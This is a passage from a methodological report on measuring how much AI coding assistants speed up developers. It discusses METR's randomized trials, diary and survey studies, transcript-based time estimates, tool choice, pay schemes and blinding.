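Active human time is a good measure of labour only if the developer does something useful in the other 45 minutes. A developer who watches the agent the whole time has spent 60 minutes on the task, even if the log records less. Switching between tasks also takes time. If the developer is interrupted once and needs five minutes to get back into the task, the labour time is 20 minutes and the ratio is 0.50.

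The choice matters even more when a developer runs several agents at once. If four tasks run side by side for an hour, and each needs 15 minutes of the developer's attention but would take 40 minutes by hand, the developer finishes 160 minutes of manual work in 60 minutes, a 2.7-fold gain. Measuring active human time gives the same gain for each task (40/15). Adding up the tasks' wall-clock times gives 240 minutes, which would make the work appear to take 50% longer with AI.

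METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. In its second trial, METR judged the recorded times unreliable for these developers.

Logging time under the wrong task can bias the result a lot. Suppose that while the agent runs, the developer in the example does a different 40-minute task by hand, in the AI-disallowed condition. The developer checks on the agent several times, for eight minutes in total, but logs those minutes under the manual task. The log then shows 15 minutes with AI and 48 without, a ratio of 0.31. The correct figures are 23 and 40, a ratio of 0.58, so the error inflates the estimated time saving from 42% to 69%.

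Telling participants to report active time worked well in METR's first trial and is still necessary, but it is no longer enough. Participants also need to know whether watching an agent counts as active time, and how to divide 15 minutes among three agents. Software that logs which window is in use could do some of this measurement, but it can't detect whether someone staring at an agent's output is reading it. A trial should record each task's start and end as well as the active minutes, so that researchers can calculate ratios for both elapsed and active time. METR's later pilot on a fixed research task set its eight-hour limit in active human time.

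### Daily ratings and activity logs

Researchers can avoid timing tasks by asking people about their day and collecting data that a company's systems already record. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial of this kind at Microsoft. The researchers randomly assigned engineers who had little or no experience of GitHub Copilot either to start using it or to continue without AI. A third group, which already used Copilot, carried on as before. Every day, the engineers rated their productivity and energy from 1 to 5 and described their work. The researchers also collected telemetry (automatic records of activity), such as pull requests and time spent in development tools, during the trial and the six weeks before it.

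The engineers who started using Copilot came to like AI coding tools more (average agreement rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) and to find them more useful (2.93 to 3.51). Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly.

None of the six telemetry measures that Butler and colleagues report showed a significant effect of Copilot, with $p$-values ranging from 0.5 to 0.9. They estimated the effect by comparing how each group's figures changed between the two periods, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if pull requests rose by two in the group with Copilot and by one in the group without it, the estimated effect would be one.

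The evidence is too weak to show that this is another case of people believing in a tool that does nothing. After dropouts and rule-breaking, only 35 engineers remained in the group that started using Copilot and 29 in the group without AI. A quarter of the group without AI had tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of the group with Copilot had never used it. Many engineers had also written little code during the three weeks because they were planning, on holiday or on call. Butler and colleagues estimated that the trial had only a 6% chance of detecting an effect on code changes (its statistical power).

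A larger trial of the same design would still have trouble measuring time savings. Someone who rates a day 4 instead of 3 may have finished more work, or may just have enjoyed it more. Time in development tools can be measured precisely, but the amount of work done in that time varies. If Copilot halves the time a feature takes and the engineer then builds a second feature, the total time in those tools doesn't change.

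The trial also shows why a survey needs a comparison group. Engineers who started using Copilot became more likely to agree that they had unique technical skills, and their score rose from 4.22 to 4.46. The score of engineers without AI rose almost as much, from 4.23 to 4.46. Without that second group, the rise could have been mistaken for an effect of Copilot. Butler and colleagues suggest that constant news about AI at the time may have made developers in both groups more confident.

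Diaries are more useful for explaining a result than for measuring one. The engineers' entries showed that many used Copilot in place of web search, which few had expected, and that AI went unused on many days because the work was meetings or email.

### Asking about speed and value

Surveys are cheap, and they can reach people who would never agree to work without AI. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median reported speedup was threefold, is one of the more careful examples. METR asked in several ways how much more valuable AI had made respondents' work. One question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A third was what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

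Someone who needs two months without AI to match one month with it should also say that half the value of their work would remain without AI. But the answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which is one reason METR gives a range of 1.4 to 2 for the median gain in value.

Some people also appear to have overstated their gains. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less.

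The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR found the answers moderately consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong, as the developers' answers were in METR's first trial.

Even if everyone answered perfectly, though, a threefold gain in speed could produce a smaller gain in value, because people change their tasks when they get AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, without AI, spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

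The old list of tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so the engineer is 33% faster on it. The new list takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so the engineer is 50% faster on that list. The gain in value should lie between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, for instance, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or by 41%.

These figures diverge as AI improves. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer is 67% faster on the old list and 200% faster on the new one, and value rises by 124%. This ordering, with the increase in value between the two speedups, holds if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, and METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

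People asked how much AI speeds them up probably think of the work they have just done, so a few tasks can dominate their answer. METR describes a person who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the person is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast on that week's work overall, though the website may be worth very little.

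Trials have the same ambiguity, because the time ratio depends on whether participants wrote their task lists with AI in mind. METR thinks the lists in its own trials probably fell between the mix of tasks people did before AI and the mix they do with it. Using tasks planned before anyone had AI would give a smaller gain but a more cautious estimate of AI's value.

### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

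Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, so researchers can see afterwards what a person asked for and what the agent produced, but not how long the work would have taken without AI. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate this time for 5,305 transcripts. They came from seven of METR's technical staff, who had used the agent Claude Code in January 2026.

The analysis divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents, which avoids the double counting described above. One language model summarised the long transcripts. Another, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work by hand, excluding time spent setting up agents.

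Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with it gave factors between about 1.5 and 13, including the uncertainty for each person. The person with the highest estimate, 11.6, had an average of 2.3 main agents running at once. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had factors of 2.1 to 6.3. Running more agents may save more time, but with only seven people, the difference could also reflect their skill or the kind of work they did.

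METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. In one check, a staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning luxuries that people choose only because they take little effort with AI. In the most extreme session, which had a factor of 196, the person sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, and few people would spend those 13 hours on such a comparison.

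Transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings with none. The day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI instead of eight, so the overall time saving is 2.5-fold.

Both the measured time with AI and the estimated time without it contain errors. Someone who sends a message at 9:05, reads the agent's code for half an hour and replies at 9:35 has worked for 30 minutes, but the method counts only two ten-minute windows. A one-line reply that takes a few seconds counts as ten minutes. METR checked the model's estimates of time without AI against only 34 estimates by people. The model's estimates typically differed from theirs by a factor of two or three, and were usually higher. When several staff members estimated their own daily savings,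 all their answers were lower than the method's. The method can therefore distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but not a 20% saving from a 20% loss.

In 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Their estimates ranked the pull requests by size in largely the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier.

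These days may not show a speed-up, even though nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal day, because an estimate 2.5 times too high would turn ten hours of work into 25. The rise over time is more convincing than the level, provided the models' errors stayed about the same, although the 2% comes from only 101 days. Epoch AI also did not measure how long the engineers actually worked, and it describes its figures as only an upper bound on the time saved.

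Both methods need checking against real working times, and METR suggests comparing transcript estimates with a randomized trial. METR's first trial could already provide a partial test because it includes developers' reported times for 110 tasks completed without AI. AI models could estimate those times from the code changes alone, and researchers could then compare the estimates with the reported times instead of with 34 human guesses.

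## Which AI tools should participants have, and how practised must they be?

Two trials that time their tasks the same way can still produce different results because "with AI" meant different things in each. In Peng and colleagues' 2022 trial, it meant suggestions that appeared as a programmer typed, while some developers in METR's second trial ran several agents at once. People also differ in how well they know a tool and how often they use it.

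### One tool or a free choice

Peng's trial and Google's each tested specific tools, so readers know which tools the results are about. But prescribing a tool means some participants have to give up one they know better, which can make AI look less useful than it is in their normal work.

In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues gave 13 of the 16 developers a Cursor Pro subscription, and the other three already had one, but on AI-allowed tasks the developers could use any AI tool or none. In the labelled recordings, they used the standard mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of tasks, its "thinking" mode on 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 11%. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of the mix of tools these developers chose in early 2025, and it cannot be attributed to Cursor or to any one model.

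Letting participants choose their own AI tools is better for measuring how AI affects people's ordinary work, but much less suitable for a company that has to judge the risks of one new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that people with several models can have them check each other's work. That may improve their results, but it makes any single model's contribution hard to isolate.

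The 19% slowdown reflects the developers' judgement about when to use AI as well as the quality of the tools. Becker and colleagues argue that if developers knew which tasks AI would speed up, and were free to use it only on those, in theory it could not slow them down overall. The paper suggests that the developers kept using AI when it slowed them down because they overrated it.

The AI-disallowed condition needs a definition too. Becker and colleagues banned autocomplete based on language models, such as GitHub Copilot, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One noted that the comparison is always with some existing technology, since code editors could complete words long before Copilot. As search engines and editors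 include more AI, a trial that allows them in both conditions measures only what the other AI tools add.

### Effect of access and effect of use

METR's 19% is an effect of access, because it comes from comparing all AI-allowed tasks with all AI-disallowed ones, whether or not the developers used AI on them. The *effect of use* is the effect on tasks where being allowed AI led the developer to use it. Statisticians call the first an intention-to-treat effect and the second a complier average effect.

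Comparing the tasks on which people used AI with the tasks on which they didn't would throw away the randomization. A safer method starts from the effect of access. On some tasks a developer wouldn't use AI even with permission, and on others the developer would use it even against the rules. The coin flip changes nothing on either, so the whole difference between the conditions must come from the remaining tasks, where permission makes the developer use AI. Their share of all tasks is the difference in use between the conditions, which gives

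$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{share using AI when allowed} - \text{share using AI when disallowed}}$$

METR's recordings supply the two shares. Developers prompted no AI model on 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks, so they did prompt one on 83.6%. They used AI on 3 of 54 AI-disallowed tasks, or 5.6%. The difference is 78 percentage points. Because METR's regression works with the logarithm of time, the effect of access to divide is log 1.19, or 0.174:

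$$\frac{0.174}{0.836-0.056} \approx 0.223, \qquad e^{0.223} \approx 1.25$$

A 19% slowdown from access to AI becomes a slowdown of about 25% from using it. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, from 2–39% to about 3–52%, so the estimated effect is larger but the evidence for it is no stronger.

The shares are uncertain. With only 44 AI-allowed recordings, the true rate of non-use could plausibly be between about 7% and 30%, which would put the effect of use between 22% and 31%. Short tasks are also overrepresented in the labelled recordings. If developers skipped AI mostly on short tasks, non-use was rarer in the whole trial, and the 25% estimate for the effect of use is too high.

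A more basic difficulty is that the 16.4% figure leaves out autocomplete. It covers tasks on which the developer never prompted a model, but developers used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, so many of the tasks counted as "no AI" involved some. If autocomplete counts as use, developers used AI on almost every AI-allowed task, the difference in use rises to about 94 percentage points, and the effect of use falls to 20%.

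The estimate of a 25% slowdown from prompting assumes that autocomplete had no effect on the tasks without prompts. If autocomplete shortened those tasks by 10%, the slowdown from prompting would have to be about 28% to produce the same overall result, or about 22% if autocomplete lengthened them by 10%. The choice of editor could also affect tasks without prompts, since a developer might open Cursor for an AI-allowed task and then never prompt it.

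These corrections are small because METR's developers mostly used AI when it was allowed and avoided it when it wasn't. The corrections are much larger when people don't follow their assignment. In the diary trial at Microsoft, a quarter of the engineers with Copilot never used it, and a quarter of those without AI had tried some. If we take those shares at face value, AI use differed by only 50 percentage points between the groups, so the estimated effect of using AI would be twice the estimated effect of having access to it, with twice the standard error.

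The effect of access is more useful to an employer, who can buy a tool but can't make everyone benefit from it. Someone asking what the tool does for people who adopt it needs the effect of use. A trial can easily report both if it records all use of the tool, including autocomplete, on every task instead of estimating it from a few dozen recordings.

### When participants break the rules

When participants in the control group use AI despite the rules, the two conditions usually become more alike, which hides part of any time saving or slowdown. One of Paskov's interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, since anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, while patients in a control group probably can't get the drug.

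At least one of the three violations in METR's recordings looked accidental. To avoid accidents, some developers did their AI-disallowed tasks in VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on. METR also stopped collecting data from one developer who had cheated widely in a first batch of tasks, and excluded all of that person's work from the results.

Excluding all of one developer's tasks is fairly safe, because those tasks were randomly assigned to the two conditions. Excluding only the tasks with forbidden AI use would be riskier, because people are probably most tempted to cheat on long, tedious tasks, which would then disappear from the AI-disallowed condition but stay in the AI-allowed one.

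The same caution applies to a proposal, reported by Paskov and colleagues, that researchers offer an amnesty after the trial, letting participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay, and then exclude the affected data. An amnesty is a good way to get honest answers, but it is better to keep the affected tasks in the analysis and use the answers to estimate the share of forbidden use in the formula above. The interviewees also suggested lending participants restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. That would work in an office or laboratory, but hardly for volunteers who maintain open-source projects from home.

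### Did METR's developers lack practice?

A common objection to METR's finding that AI slowed developers down is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all (93%) had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only seven of the 16 (44%) had used Cursor.

METR trained each developer in a 30-minute call, which also covered the rules and record-keeping. During the call, developers had to show that they could ask Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. Afterwards, METR looked through some of the recordings and occasionally emailed tips, such as to tell the agent explicitly which files were relevant.

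The seven developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as the others, which suggests that inexperience did not cause the slowdown. Experience with Copilot or chatbots made no visible difference either, and the slowdown was much the same excluding each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks.

Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had already spent using Cursor, including time before and during the trial. They found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Above 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help, but only one developer had that much experience.

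After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had reported the wrong figure and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI. Adding this developer's tasks to the most experienced group changes the group's result from a time saving of about 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues left the chart unchanged to treat all developers' answers alike, and put the correction in a footnote.

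Neither version of the figure is strong evidence. If the two developers did 15 tasks each, with the spread between tasks assumed in earlier examples, the standard error of their combined result would be about 0.26 on the log scale. An estimated ratio of 1.0 would then be consistent with anything from 40% less time to 65% more. No effect is still better than a 19% slowdown, so the corrected data are compatible with a benefit from long practice but aren't evidence of one. Experience also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who find a tool useful tend to spend more hours with it.

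An unfamiliar editor could also have caused the slowdown. A developer who has spent years customizing another editor, such as PyCharm or Neovim, and knows its shortcuts by heart may lose time in Cursor even if the AI helps. Becker and colleagues therefore looked separately at developers who used comparable editors in both conditions, such as VS Code without AI and Cursor with it. Developers describe these two as equivalent when the AI features are off. AI slowed this group down by 24%, so unfamiliar editors are unlikely to explain the result.

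One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project of about a million lines, reached a similar conclusion after the trial. His employer barred most outside coding tools, so he had previously used mainly autocomplete and chat windows in his spare time. But he thought agents were easy to learn and that METR's training and some reading had prepared him well enough. He thought a bigger problem was that the agent did not follow the project's conventions, even when neighbouring folders contained many examples, so he had to keep checking its work.

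His account also shows what short training can't teach. While writing a long series of similar tests, he refined his instructions until the agent produced three or four in a row that needed no changes, although it always went wrong again later. He didn't write standing instructions or build special tools for the agent, because he doubted that the effort would be worthwhile over nine AI-allowed tasks.

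He was probably right. If such preparation takes five hours and then saves 15 minutes per task, he would need 20 tasks to recover the time. Over nine tasks he would save only two and a quarter hours, two and three quarters less than he spent. Someone who uses AI on every task all year would recover the five hours within weeks. A short trial therefore discourages the kind of preparation that heavy users do, and forbidding AI on half the tasks doubles the wait to recover the time.

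Lack of basic skill is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown. Lack of deep experience could still explain it, and Becker and colleagues say that developers with much more practice might have saved time. But few developers had hundreds of hours with coding agents in early 2025, so a trial of such people would have measured the effect for only a small minority.

### How much practice to require

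The right level of practice depends on whether a trial is meant to measure how much AI helps people now or how much it will help them once they know the tools. Another of Paskov's interviewees expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but more after six months of learning. Trials often report the effect before people have learned the tools, when readers want to know the effect afterwards.

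In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on molecular biology tasks. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, half had only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the full set of core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

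Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, described its lessons in a post for METR (2026). The models could interpret photographs, which might have helped participants work out why an experiment had failed, but 40% never uploaded an image. Righetti doesn't know whether uploading images would have changed the outcome. More generally, he argues that such a trial measures the combination of a model's ability and people's skill at using it, so a disappointing result can come from either.

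These were novices, and engineers learn software tools faster than most people. Even so, unused features are a good reason to record how participants work as well as how long they take. For trials meant to find the most a model can do, most interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants should either receive training or already know such tools. For a trial of ordinary work, heavy training would be a mistake because it would make participants more skilled than the people the result is supposed to describe.

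In trials that randomize people, more experienced AI users may land in the AI group by chance, which makes the tool look better than it is. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting participants by experience and then randomizing within each level so that both groups contain the same mix. Trials that randomize tasks don't need this, because each person works in both conditions.

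*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing such subgroups in advance and recruiting enough people to compare them. Comparing subgroups takes much more data than estimating the overall effect with the same precision. If half of METR's tasks had come from practised users and half from beginners, the standard error of the difference between the two effects would have been about twice that of the overall effect. The trial could have distinguished that difference from chance only if the time ratio for one half had been about 1.37 times the ratio for the other.

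### Heavy users and work without AI

Participants with more practice using AI are more likely to have lost some of their ability to work without it, which would raise the measured uplift.

*Cyborg evals*, a post on an AI forum, gives a strong version of this worry, using a hypothetical task that engineers could do without AI in eight hours in 2024 but that now takes them 20. If the task takes four hours with AI, the apparent speedup rises from twofold to fivefold.

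The post gives no data for the 20 hours. Its main evidence is METR's finding that 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This shows that developers dislike doing such tasks unaided, but they may still do them as fast as before. In the Anthropic trial, engineers who used AI while learning a new Python library understood it less well than those who didn't, but they were beginners with that library. None of the trials described so far measures whether experienced engineers have become slower at work they used to do unaided.

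The effect could still matter for METR's second trial, in which returning developers had a time ratio of 0.82, an 18% saving. If their work without AI had become 10% slower since early 2025, the ratio against their original speed would be 0.90, and the saving would shrink to about 10%. Ten developers took part in both trials, so METR could check whether their AI-disallowed tasks overran their forecasts by more in the second trial. This check would miss any slowdown that the developers had allowed for in their forecasts.

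Whether this counts as a bias depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. A company that wants to know what would happen if its AI tools failed should use its current engineers as the comparison group, even though their skills have faded. Someone estimating how much AI has added to software development since 2022 should use engineers who never came to rely on it, but they are increasingly hard to find. A trial that compares two AI models avoids the problem.

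### Models that change during a trial

A tool can change even when researchers prescribe it. One of Paskov's interviewees was planning a cybersecurity study when a model began to refuse far more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee warned that in a three-month study, such an update could go unnoticed and leave researchers comparing "apples and oranges."

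The damage from an update depends on who receives it and when. If only some participants get it, or some get it much earlier than others, people in the same condition receive different treatments. If everyone gets it on the same day, the comparison between conditions can remain fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the tool. For example, if the time ratio is 1.0 before the update and 0.7 after it, with equal numbers of tasks in each period, a regression on log time would give about 0.84, which is not the correct ratio for either version.

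Researchers who record the date and model for each task can analyse the two periods separately, but the estimate for each period will be less precise than one from all the data. Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown they found for each month, and the intervals for January and May were too wide to fit on the chart.

Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to fix the model version for the whole trial. This works well for a fixed task that takes an afternoon, and for a trial meant to judge one particular model. In a trial of people's own work over several months, a fixed model gradually falls behind the tools participants could use outside the trial. They may resent having to use it, and the result will apply to a way of working they have already stopped using. In such a trial, letting participants choose their tools and keeping good records is better, even though the treatment then changes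 over time.

### Results about yesterday's tools

Even a frozen model is soon out of date. METR's developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models by the time the paper came out. Companies launched four new frontier models during the biology trial. Its results appeared in February 2026, after a team of four had worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. A trial of a development programme can take two years or longer, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that the model tested may no longer be available when the results appear.

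AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a careful trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Righetti therefore doesn't expect a trial for every release. He proposes large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies can run on every new model in between. If constant evidence were needed, researchers could keep a trial going, adding new participants and models as they arrive.

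Righetti's argument is partly about cost. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and he considers it straightforward to give participants one more model once they have been recruited. However, dividing 153 people into three groups instead of two to test the extra model makes the confidence interval for each comparison about 22% wider. Righetti sees a shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money.

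His schedule suits biology better than software, at least for now. A delay of some months may be tolerable in biology because companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial shows that it is more dangerous than they thought. But a trial of last year's agent does little to help an engineer decide whether to use this month's.

Some of a trial's results remain useful after the AI model it tested is outdated. Righetti values the biology trial partly because it established how well novices do without AI. Experts had disagreed about this, and later trials can use the result as a baseline. Data from software trials on how long engineers take without AI could serve the same purpose, provided that their ability to work without it doesn't change in the meantime.

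## How should participants be paid, and who can be blinded?

METR paid the developers in its first trial $150 an hour, regardless of how much they finished. Peng's web-server trial paid people more for finishing sooner. Pay and knowing whether a task allows AI can each change how people work and who takes part.

### Pay by the hour, by the task or by result

As mentioned earlier, Becker and colleagues avoided bonuses for finished issues because developers might have split their issues or lowered their standards.

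Lower standards are a bigger danger than split issues, because standards can fall further in one condition than in the other. METR's developers listed their issues before randomization, so splitting them would have made tasks smaller in both conditions. But suppose careful work takes 100 minutes with or without AI. A developer in a hurry might finish in 90 minutes by hand, but in 60 with AI by accepting code without reading it. The ratio of time with AI to time without it would fall from 1 to 0.67, and most of the apparent saving would come from skipped checking.

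A flat fee per task also gives people less reason to finish the tasks they must do by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI. At $50 an hour, it pays $50 without AI and $25 with it, or $37.50 on average. A flat fee of $37.50 costs the researchers the same, but people assigned to work without AI spend twice as long for the same money. In the earlier model of which tasks developers finish, a developer paid $50 an hour would complete this task by hand if an hour of free time were worth less than $100 to them. With the flat fee, that limit drops to $75, so more AI-disallowed tasks would go unfinished.

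Peng and colleagues could pay for speed because the work counted as done once it passed 12 automatic tests. But their scheme favoured the people with Copilot. The average time without it was 161 minutes, which earned the lowest payment, $20. People who learn that they were randomly assigned to the worse-paid group may give up. Researchers can avoid this by awarding bonuses within each group, for instance to its fastest quarter. This is harder when people bring their own work, because the tasks differ in size and a bonus for finishing faster than they forecast rewards them for inflating their forecasts.

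Another option is to fix the working time and measure what people achieve in it, so that nobody can lengthen their paid hours by working slowly. In its pilot with two AI models, METR gave participants eight hours to make a script that fine-tunes an AI model run faster.

### When hourly pay distorts the time ratio

At $150 an hour, a developer who stretches a two-hour task to three hours earns an extra $150. METR had some protection against this, because the developers wanted the work done for their own projects and METR told them it would pay for only about 40 hours each. Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part, but they couldn't test this because they paid everyone the same rate.

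Slow work doesn't necessarily distort the result. The next table starts from a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI when people work at their normal pace.

| How people slow down | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 20% in both conditions | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 20 minutes in both conditions | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 20% with AI only | 100 | 96 | 0.96 |
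| 20% without AI only | 120 | 80 | 0.67 |

As with errors in reported time, if participants slow down by the same proportion in both conditions, the ratio doesn't change, and random differences only add noise. Adding a fixed number of minutes to every task pulls the ratio towards 1, which understates any effect. Slowing down in only one condition causes the serious distortions.

AI could cause that by making slow work more comfortable. A developer tired of a bug may happily keep prompting an agent for an hour, but would hurry to finish if they had to type every line. Hourly pay gives them little reason to stop prompting. Becker and colleagues considered this explanation for the slowdown and called the evidence unclear. Developers disagreed about whether AI made the work easier, but Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that the 69% who kept using Cursor did so only because they misjudged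 its effect on their speed.

That retention figure is weak evidence of comfort, however. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to keep a tool even if it isn't pleasant to use. Seven of them had also used Cursor before the trial, so some may have gone back to an old habit. METR asked developers to rate the effort each issue required from 1 to 5, and comparing those ratings between the two conditions would be a better test. The agreement between reported times and screen recordings doesn't show whether the work was comfortable, because both measure only how long it took.

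Even if AI had no effect on speed, developers could conceivably have taken 19% longer on AI-allowed tasks just because they were more relaxed. But if AI had saved the 24% of time they forecast, they would have had to take 57% longer (1.19/0.76) from being relaxed to produce the same result, which is hard to believe of people working on projects they cared about.

Most engineers at companies receive a salary, which, like hourly pay, doesn't reward them for finishing a particular task early. If AI leads them to work more slowly but with less effort, their employer gets the slower work. A trial with hourly pay therefore measures something the employer should know, and the slowdown isn't always a bias. A trial meant to measure how fast people can work with AI when speed matters needs to reward speed.

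### Participants know whether they have AI

*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing which condition a participant or task is in. In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one, so expectations about the drug affect both groups equally. AI assistance has no equivalent placebo. Participants would notice within minutes that a fake assistant was returning useless code, and using it would waste time that people without an assistant don't lose.

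Paskov and colleagues list the effects of participants' expectations among the main challenges for trials of AI assistance. They say that other fields have the same problem, but that the usual remedies are inadequate when the treatment is a language model.

Some participants may try especially hard when they have AI, because the tool is new or because they want it to succeed. This extra effort makes the tool look better than it is. Others may try harder without AI, to prove that they don't need it. Social scientists call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. It shortens the AI-disallowed tasks and makes AI look less useful than it is.

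Participants may also act on what they think the researchers want. METR wrote in its recruitment notice that the trial would "test the effectiveness of AI software engineering tools" and that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research. A developer who wanted to please METR could have guessed that a speed-up was the interesting result and worked faster with AI. The trial found a slowdown, so a wish to please probably did not cause it. If the developers' own optimism about AI affected how hard they worked, that should also have pushed the result towards a speed-up.

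### Did the trial make developers overuse AI?

Developers who wanted to help could still have slowed themselves down by using AI too much. They were free to ignore it, but they knew they were in a study of AI tools, and METR had trained them on Cursor and asked them to note which models they used. Several developers told Becker and colleagues that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively.

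After the trial, METR asked each developer whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. The estimated slowdown was greater among developers who had experimented or used AI as much as possible. We would expect this if overuse contributed to the slowdown, but Becker and colleagues see no clear effect and describe the slowdowns as similar in their summary of the evidence.

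The comparison is too weak to settle the question. As with the comparison of practised users and beginners, 16 developers are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The developers also labelled themselves after the work was over, and people who experiment a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Overuse of AI could explain a good part of the slowdown, but only if the trial changed the developers' habits a lot. In the labelled recordings, developers prompted AI on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks, and prompting it slowed them by an estimated 25%. By a rough calculation, if they would normally have prompted it on only half of those tasks, and AI slowed all tasks equally, access to AI would have slowed them by about 12% instead of 19%. The slowdown would have been smaller still if they had used AI on the tasks it suited best.

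Future trials could measure this change by recording how often participants use AI in the weeks before the trial. If someone normally prompts an agent on half their tasks but on nine in ten during the trial, the researchers will know that the trial itself has changed the treatment. The instructions should also state that a task done without AI is as useful to the researchers as one done with it.

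### Graders, analysts and model names

Participants have to know whether they can use AI, but the people who grade their work don't have to. This matters because some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A grader who distrusts AI may mark down code because it came from the AI-allowed condition, and one who is enthusiastic about AI may mark it up.

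Agents often sign what they produce, and METR notes that about 4% of the commits on GitHub list Claude Code as their author. To hide the condition from graders, someone outside the grading team would have to remove these signatures and any mention of AI in comments and descriptions. The style of the code may still reveal the condition, which researchers can check by asking graders to guess the condition of each change. A grader who can't tell will usually guess correctly on 40 to 60 of 100 changes. A grader who gets 80 right can often recognise AI-assisted work, and the researchers should then treat the grades with more caution.

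People who label screen recordings can't be blinded, since the AI appears on the screen. Becker and colleagues also reviewed the tasks that developers had dropped, to see whether the assigned condition had influenced the decision to drop them. Reviewers can be blinded for that kind of judgement, because they can work from the task description and the developer's explanation after someone has removed any reference to AI.

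Analysts make many choices that can change a result, such as which tasks to exclude and which regression to use. In METR's first trial, the raw averages showed a 34% slowdown and the main regression showed 19%. An analyst who knows which choice gives the more welcome answer may lean towards it without noticing. To prevent this, a colleague can shuffle the condition labels before handing over the data. The analyst then writes the whole analysis using the shuffled labels, which hide any real effect, and runs it once on the true ones. The colleague also has to remove columns that reveal the condition, such as the AI model used.

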